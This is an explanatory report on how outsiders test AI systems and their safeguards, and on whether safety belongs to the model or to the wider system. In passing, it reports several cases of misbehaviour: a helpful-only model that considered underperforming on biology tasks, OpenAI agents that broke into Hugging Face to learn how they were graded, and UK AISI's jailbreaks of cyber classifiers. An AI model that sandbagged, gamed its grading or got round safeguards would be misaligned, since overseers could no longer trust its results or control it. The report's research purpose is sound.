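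The API leaves out the chat app's prompt and memory, and researchers can add their own prompt. With Fable 5, it also makes the classifiers easier to study. Anthropic says a blocked API request returns a category for the refusal, so testers can count how often the classifiers block requests and on which subjects. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, tested Fable 5 before its launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly on science questions.

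The API doesn't provide the same model without classifiers, and relying on the developer's score for that model can give a badly wrong estimate of the classifiers' effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. Anthropic reports a score of 59.0% without tools for Mythos 5, the model without those classifiers. If diverting 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8 explained the whole gap, Opus would have to score about 67 points lower than Mythos on those questions ($6/0.09$). By Anthropic's figures, the two models are only about nine points apart on the full exam. Much of the six-point gap therefore probably comes from differences in how the two organizations ran the test, but Artificial Analysis couldn't check this because Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available.

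Monitoring can also discourage outside testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, keeps some of its questions private so that developers can't train on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days.

Outsiders do compare safeguards across companies, and FAR.AI published a leaderboard of them in July 2026.

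### Programs, contractors and government testers

Some company programs only make testing cheaper. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered researchers free API credit, which pays for larger experiments but doesn't let them examine any more of the system.

Anthropic's trusted-access programs give some outsiders more access. In June, it let vetted partners that defend critical software use Mythos 5, and it was setting up a similar program for biology. A partner with access to both Mythos and Fable could send the same requests to each and measure what Fable's extra safeguards do. But Anthropic chooses these partners for their work on software defense or biology, so a researcher who only wants to study the safeguards may not qualify.

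Contracted testers can get a version of a model that ordinary customers never see. Anthropic had a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte test what Mythos 5 could contribute to biological weapons. Participants in Anthropic's biology exercises generally used an early helpful-only version with web search and research tools. The panel could examine the model's knowledge with most refusals removed, which API users can't do. It judged Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview.

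However, they tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 rather than the final model that Anthropic released. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but didn't compare them directly. It also noticed that the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but it means that tests of even a helpful-only model may not reveal everything the weights can do.

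Government institutes can examine both the model and its safeguards before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured Mythos 5's hacking ability and separately attacked the cyber safeguards. Its testers took a few hours to get a single harmful request through and two days to extend the method to longer tasks with an agent. Together, these tests give results with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommend. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards around the time of the June export controls.

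Expert testers often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

The paper proposes three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about the system around it. The table shows what each level would let an evaluator do with the product's layers.

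| Layer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Turn them on and off | Read their verdicts on each request and answer | Test them separately from the model |
| System prompt and harness | See the prompt and a list of tools and permissions | See how the developer configured the tools and the model's output settings | See how the harness builds its prompts and runs its loop |
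| Information on safeguards | A list of them | Their cutoffs and error rates | The data used for refusal training |

The first level would already let an evaluator run the same model with the classifiers on and off, which is the most useful comparison for separating the effects of the weights from those of the safeguards. But Anthropic now requires external evaluations to keep the blocking classifiers on. It has reason to be careful, since an evaluator with the classifiers off could misuse the model or leak its output. The paper argues that companies can manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and audit logs.

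The framework is for testing dangerous abilities, so it leaves out some layers that matter for other harms. For example, it has no separate entry for memory, so an evaluator with access to every classifier could still be unable to study how a year of stored notes affects ChatGPT's advice.

### Inside the company, with redactions

METR has had some of the deepest access of any outside group. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents working inside those companies, so it studied systems that the public couldn't use.

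METR then spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

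METR used internal data to investigate the cause of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Nobody could have worked that out from the API or the weights. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Readers of the assessment can check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement let METR share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

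The redactions matter because the answer depends on judgment. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside statistician who thinks 1.4 is a better estimate than 2 can't examine that evidence to settle the question.

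Deep access can still show that a company's public account is too reassuring. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

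This project shows how much access outsiders can get inside a company, but it didn't study the safety of Claude's products or measure what a system prompt, memory or classifier adds. A similar arrangement could cover those layers. Redactions might matter less there, because a company could publish failure rates with and without a filter while keeping the filter's design secret.

### The safeguards that users couldn't see

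All of these routes depend on the tester knowing which system is answering. Some users of Fable 5 didn't know this for about two days in June 2026.

In its June 9 launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus 4.8. The system card described another safeguard that the post did not mention. Anthropic has since replaced that passage of the system card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original.

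The extra safeguard covered requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the software for pre-training or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic listed several methods for doing this:

- It could change the prompt that the model received.
- It could use steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations while it runs.
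- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often a separate set that the developer can attach to the model when needed.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the least likely to obey them.

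Many AI researchers were furious about Fable 5's silent safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains that people working on AI safety couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger it, because training models to be safer and studying their internals can look a lot like frontier development. Its author talked to many safety researchers in the first 24 hours and found them very hesitant to use Fable 5. The essay adds that users can't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost much of the feedback that normally helps it correct an overcautious classifier.

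Anthropic reversed the policy by June 11. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, and that takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. It had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It apologized and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal.

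The technical part of that explanation is reasonable. UK AISI had recently published an attack that finds jailbreaks by repeatedly changing a prompt and checking whether the classifier flags it. This is hard to do if the attacker never learns what was flagged. Making the safeguard visible also had a downside. A commenter on the silent safeguards essay reported that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect math in a published machine learning paper. That looks like a false positive, but the user knew the handover had happened.

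The system card's changelog for June 11 records the change. The current text describes only the visible fallback, except in a short section on the model's welfare, which describes the first version as having "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". According to that section, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but the version Anthropic launched didn't increase signs of distress in the model. The changelog also records corrections to figures in three sections that used "Mythos" instead of "Fable". A researcher citing the system card therefore needs to give the version's date as well as the title.

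### What a hidden change does to a measurement

The formula for a mixture of two models also works here, with the weakened Fable in place of the fallback. A tester can count the requests diverted to a visible fallback, but sees only the combined score when the safeguard is hidden. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 60% of a set of AI research tasks and the weakened version solves 40%. If the safeguard acts on half of the tasks, the score is $0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 50\%$. The tester could not tell this from a single model that solves half the tasks.

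For most research, the effect would have been negligible. Even if the safeguard ruined every answer it altered, a test that resembled average traffic would lose only 0.03 points out of 100. But the affected requests weren't spread evenly. If the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have altered more than $0.03/0.1$, or 30%, of what they sent. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been more than 3%. The real share is unknown, but it could have been high for anyone testing how well Fable 5 does AI research.

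An error in that kind of test would be particularly unfortunate because evaluators measure a model's ability to do AI research partly to judge whether it could dangerously speed up AI development. The hidden safeguard would have made the model look less capable and therefore less worrying, even though anyone who could use the weights without the safeguard would still have had the model's full ability. It could also have misled researchers studying sandbagging, who might have mistaken answers that Anthropic had weakened for deliberate underperformance by the model.

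A suspicious tester could have compared AI development tasks with equally difficult tasks in other kinds of software. They would need about 385 tasks of each kind to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even then, the gap might exist because the model was worse at AI development to begin with.

The methods for checking endpoints wouldn't have helped much either. Counting billed tokens, as Parikh did, might expose extra text in the prompt, but a steering vector adds no text. Statistical comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Fable. Fine-tuning also complicates the claim that Fable and Mythos have identical weights. If Anthropic attached extra trained weights for certain requests, the two ran different weights on those requests.

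People learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's disclosure, not from a test. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that this is a general problem. Claude's constitution tells the model to be open about any way it is failing to help, but a change made while the model runs can push it toward concealment without changing its training goals. A company could also apply such a change to one political group or even one person. Forethought suggests that companies publish "system specs" describing how the whole product should behave, promise not to make such changes without disclosing them, and eventually let third parties verify the promise. Even unverified, the promise would give employees a clear standard to cite if they saw the company break it.

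### Rebuilding a system from open parts

Outsiders who can't see inside a commercial system can try to build something similar. They can take an open-weight model, give it a company's published system prompt, and add open-source tools and filters. They can then remove any part and rerun a test, which they usually can't do with a closed product.

Outside researchers could use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as the classifier. It takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and gives a verdict, so researchers can change the rules without retraining it. OpenAI tested it on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the classifier got all of them right. The 120b version scored 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal classifier.

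Both scores look poor partly because the test is strict. If each item had five policies (a number chosen only for illustration) and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean getting about 86% of the individual judgments right, and 52.2% would mean about 88%. The open classifier may therefore not be far behind the internal one on any single policy.

Even with similar accuracy, the two classifiers could miss different texts, and an attack that beats one might fail against the other. A rebuilt system also lacks OpenAI's actual policies and cutoffs, its rules for handling flags, and its monitoring across many requests. Researchers can use a rebuilt system to study how a classifier interacts with a model's own refusals, but not to measure ChatGPT's failure rate.

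Harnesses are easier to reproduce because some companies publish the ones they use. OpenCode, Mini-SWE-agent and OpenAI's Codex are open source, so researchers can change the built-in instructions and rerun a test.

An open harness also helps different testers get comparable results, because they can all run it. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic switched to Mini-SWE-agent after finding that an older harness timed out 2.7 times as often at one setting. Anthropic got 83% for GPT-5.5 with Mini-SWE-agent, while Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, got 81%.

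Outsiders have no substitute for a closed model's weights. A harness can affect one model far more than others, as in the case of GLM-5.3. If a layer such as a harness affects an open model, that is therefore a reason to test for the same effect in Claude or ChatGPT, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be there.

The same problem affects comparisons between open models and finished products. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that fights antisemitism, has tested how open-weight models respond to requests for antisemitic and dangerous material. A harmful answer from a model run on its own, outside any product, shows what people who download the model can get from it. If two open models run with the same prompt and settings and one gives harmful answers more often, the difference most likely comes from their weights.

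If a guarded product does better than both, the reason is much less clear. Its developer may have trained it to refuse more reliably, or a system prompt or filter may be blocking the same kind of answer that the open models gave. The result is still useful to someone choosing between the product and an unguarded download, but it doesn't show that closed weights are safer than open ones. The ADL can't test that by removing the product's added layers, but it could put equivalent layers around the open models.

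### What the rules require

The main rules on external testing come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can choose to sign. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information about them and enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times as long as the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. However, the developer may still be changing the model during a longer evaluation, so the version it releases may differ from the one evaluators started with.

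The code doesn't define exactly what "appropriate" access means. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and *Expanding External Access* matches these to its three levels of access. Under the paper's interpretation, which isn't part of the code, a company could follow best practice by letting evaluators query the model and giving them basic information about its safeguards.

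The code's safety rules apply to models rather than to the systems companies build from them. The rules call for signatories to consider the software around a model when assessing its risks, so a developer can't reasonably ignore tools and harnesses. But they don't require outside testing of the finished product with its real prompt, memory and filters.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or a search service within it, as a very large platform or search engine. The data could show how often users encounter a failure, which researchers can't learn from the weights alone.

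Researchers also need to know that a company won't punish them for testing. Signatories to the code agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as leaving users' private data alone. This helps people who have access under the code, but it gives much less reassurance to a researcher who tries jailbreaks from a personal account, which may break the company's terms of service and get the account banned.

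Better access before release might have exposed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. An evaluator with the paper's second level of access could see which requests the classifiers flagged, even if the model's answers looked normal. The code gives companies considerable discretion over whether evaluators get that access.

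## Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

The EU code's safety rules apply to models, and a lot of AI safety research also treats safety as something a model either has or lacks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this is mostly a mistake. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it has four steps:

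1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually can't see what that is, and an attacker can make sure that it doesn't.
3. A model that has to decide alone will therefore help some attackers, refuse many harmless requests, or both.
4. The main defenses against misuse should therefore be outside the model.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email. It might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model is never shown. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails, which would also stop people from using it for marketing. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defenses because they can check the link.

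Disinformation is even harder for a model to prevent. An attacker can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards, so a model could help without ever writing a false sentence. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them.

### When refusing everything makes sense

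The first two steps are hard to dispute for cases like phishing. But it doesn't follow from a model's inability to tell good requests from bad ones that the defense belongs elsewhere. The model can still refuse all of them, and sometimes it should. Let $p$ be the share of requests of some kind that are malicious, $H$ the harm from answering a malicious one, and $B$ the benefit from answering a harmless one. Refusing them all is better than answering them all if

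$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, $H$ has to be more than 999 times $B$. Requests for ordinary emails fall far below that ratio. Requests for detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen might exceed it, because a single success could kill many people.

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile tradeoff, and that developers can try to enforce this in the model, at least if the weights are closed. So a defense in the model is sometimes worthwhile even when the model lacks context, though it blocks more legitimate uses.

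### Red teaming and open models

Narayanan and Kapoor want to change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They think testers should find out what new abilities attackers are gaining, and that there is no point in asking whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. For example, if AI can automate a whole attack, from gathering personal details to hiding the traces, defenders need to know early.

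They also want outsiders to lead this work, because developers have a reason not to search too thoroughly. A company can train a model not to give a dangerous answer, but if it finds that many harmless-looking answers can be combined into a hacking tool, it has no such fix and has to admit that it's releasing the tool anyway.

If the main defenses are outside the model, publishing the weights may also matter less than people assume. Narayanan and Kapoor propose asking, for each kind of misuse, how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. In 2024, they judged that open models added little risk for finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk for non-consensual sexual images. They acknowledged one notable advantage of closed models: a provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

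In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the pair respond to the objection that developers could give the model more context. They argue that a model would need extensive personal information to judge a user's intent. Providing it would break the security principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, and attackers could try to extract the data. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that restricting models gives defenders little extra time, and they would rather invest in defenses such as better screening of synthetic biology orders.

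In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and they now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk. Their low risk rating for open models in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to models that can write working exploits.

### Upstream and downstream safety

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks it takes skill to find the best place for each measure, and that blanket statements ruling out either place don't help.

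Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and say that aligning models is useful, and O'Keefe agrees that some measures belong outside the model. The main difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor would look outside the model first unless the case is exceptional, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. The pathogen example favors O'Keefe, since a general preference for outside defenses doesn't account for how much harm one missed request could do.

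In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for work on a general model's abilities and safeguards, mostly without a particular use in mind. "Downstream" safety is the older practice of assessing a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be switching off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Testing the robot alone couldn't show which of these protections it needs.

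Researchers in the two traditions also expect very different failure rates. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreak success rates in upstream tests are in the tens of percent, whereas a downstream target might be one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. If every operation involved an attack and 10% of attacks got past the model, the rest of the system would have to stop all but one in 100,000 of those attacks to meet a target of one dangerous failure in a million operations. The model's 10% rate might be acceptable if attacks are rare or successful ones do little damage, so the rate alone is not enough to judge whether the system is safe.

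McDermid and colleagues still see a use for upstream work. They want model developers to describe general ways their models fail, so that engineers can check what each failure would do in a particular product. For example, a model may do worse in conditions unlike its training data. The engineers of a self-driving car would then ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause a dangerous maneuver.

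### When a person wants to do harm

Misuse best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the harmful purpose is in the user's mind and the user can lie about it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three leading models changed their answers when only the stated context changed. It proposes judging the substance of a request instead, including how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying fully. Irregular's companion article, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, adds that attacks split across several requests still require wider safeguards.

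*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It argues that content alone can't show whether a request is harmful, because the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. It therefore proposes that the system verify something hard to fake, such as the user's employer or identity. Anthropic does a version of this by offering Mythos only to vetted organizations. A system can combine the two proposals by judging a request's risk from its content and using verification to decide who may make it.

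Verification supports the claim that misuse defenses need information from outside the model. But it also shows that defenses outside the model can still be part of the developer's product, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly emphasize defenses further away, such as email filters.

Their claim that the model lacks context is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. Suppose an attacker has one agent read an employee's profile, write the phishing email, build a fake login page and try the stolen password. That agent has plenty of context for refusing. The attacker can hide the plan by splitting the work among separate sessions, but this takes effort, and a provider that monitors accounts may still connect the sessions. No provider can do this when the attacker runs downloaded weights.

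### When nobody asked for the harm

Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a folder but leave the contracts alone, and the agent deletes the contracts. The model had all the context it needed, so the explanation that works for phishing doesn't work here. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that their argument applies less strongly outside misuse.

The model's tendencies clearly matter in this case, but so does the harness:

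$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success, given an attempt})$$

If a model tries to delete protected files in one run out of 100, and permission checks stop 99% of attempts, the user loses files in one run out of 10,000. Turning off the checks raises this to one in 100 with the same weights. Keeping the checks but using a model that tries to delete the files in one run out of ten gives one in 1,000. The harm rate depends on both the model and the harness, so it makes little sense to attribute the system's safety to only one of them. The two rates can also be linked, since a more capable model may be better at getting around the checks.

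People disagree about which factor to work on. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how their test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while security specialists mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security specialists, arguing that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in and that extra investment in control would probably do more good than extra investment in alignment. They also say that control isn't solved and will get harder as agents improve.

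Other work also looks beyond the model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method that treats people, organizations and machines as one control structure and identifies where control failed. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behavior may help OpenAI defend itself, because they overlook the test environment and management's decisions.

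AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which gives this objection some support. Controls protect only the deployments that have them, while a tendency trained into the weights is copied along with them. But testers can't yet reliably confirm that a model has no bad tendencies, so an operator who gives an agent real permissions would be reckless to rely on training alone.

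### Cause, prevention and testing

Much of the argument comes from treating three questions as one: where harm arises, where to prevent it, and what to test. The answers can differ even for a single kind of harm.

| Case | Where the harm arises | Where to prevent it | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | The fake page and the stolen password | Mostly email filters and browser warnings | How much of a whole attack the model can automate |
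| Sexual images made without consent | The use of a real person's likeness without permission | Partly in the model, by refusing all nudes | The model, before and after someone removes its refusals |
| An agent that deletes protected files | The user's files, when the harness carries out the action | Training and permissions | The model in its harness, counting blocked attempts too |

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from harm that has already happened. It argues that harms come from whole social and technical systems, so making each part less hazardous may not reduce harm. For example, the levee failures during Hurricane Katrina led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to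 the deaths.

Testing the model is still worthwhile, even though it isn't enough, because one model can go into thousands of products and it would be wasteful for every company to discover the same weakness separately. For open weights, UK AISI also suggests measuring the model's worst-case abilities after harmful fine-tuning.

### What the EU AI Act assumes

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. By that standard, the gpt-oss download is a model and ChatGPT is a system that contains one. The European Commission says an AI agent will typically be a system that contains a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules apply.

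A company generally can't avoid the model rules by selling only a finished product. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into a company's own product normally still counts as placing the model on the market. An exception for some purely internal uses doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable or influential ones. The model duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

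The law therefore treats safety as partly a property of the model and partly a property of the system, and divides the duties between the companies that supply them. This is sensible, but the line between model and system is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions of "AI model" are scarce and often depend on how a system is defined, which makes it hard to assign separate duties. For example, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity probe is separate from the model but depends on the model's activations.

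Developers of open-weight models can't leave all the safety work to the companies that build products. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that open-source models may be exempt from some duties, but that providers of models with systemic risk must take steps to make them safe and secure even if they are open source. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each fails in different ways. An open-weight developer can apply the first two, but can only offer the third for others to use.

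Engineers have faced a similar problem with electric car motors. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it was to assess a motor without knowing whether a car would have one on the rear axle, one for each wheel or some other arrangement. They had to consider every likely use, which was more complicated than analyzing an actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The developer can still test the model in common harnesses, with web search attached and with its refusals removed, and publish the ways it fails so that others can plan for them. For phishing, the developer can reasonably rely on existing email filters. If the tests show a serious danger that nobody else can stop, the developer's last effective safeguard is to keep the weights private.
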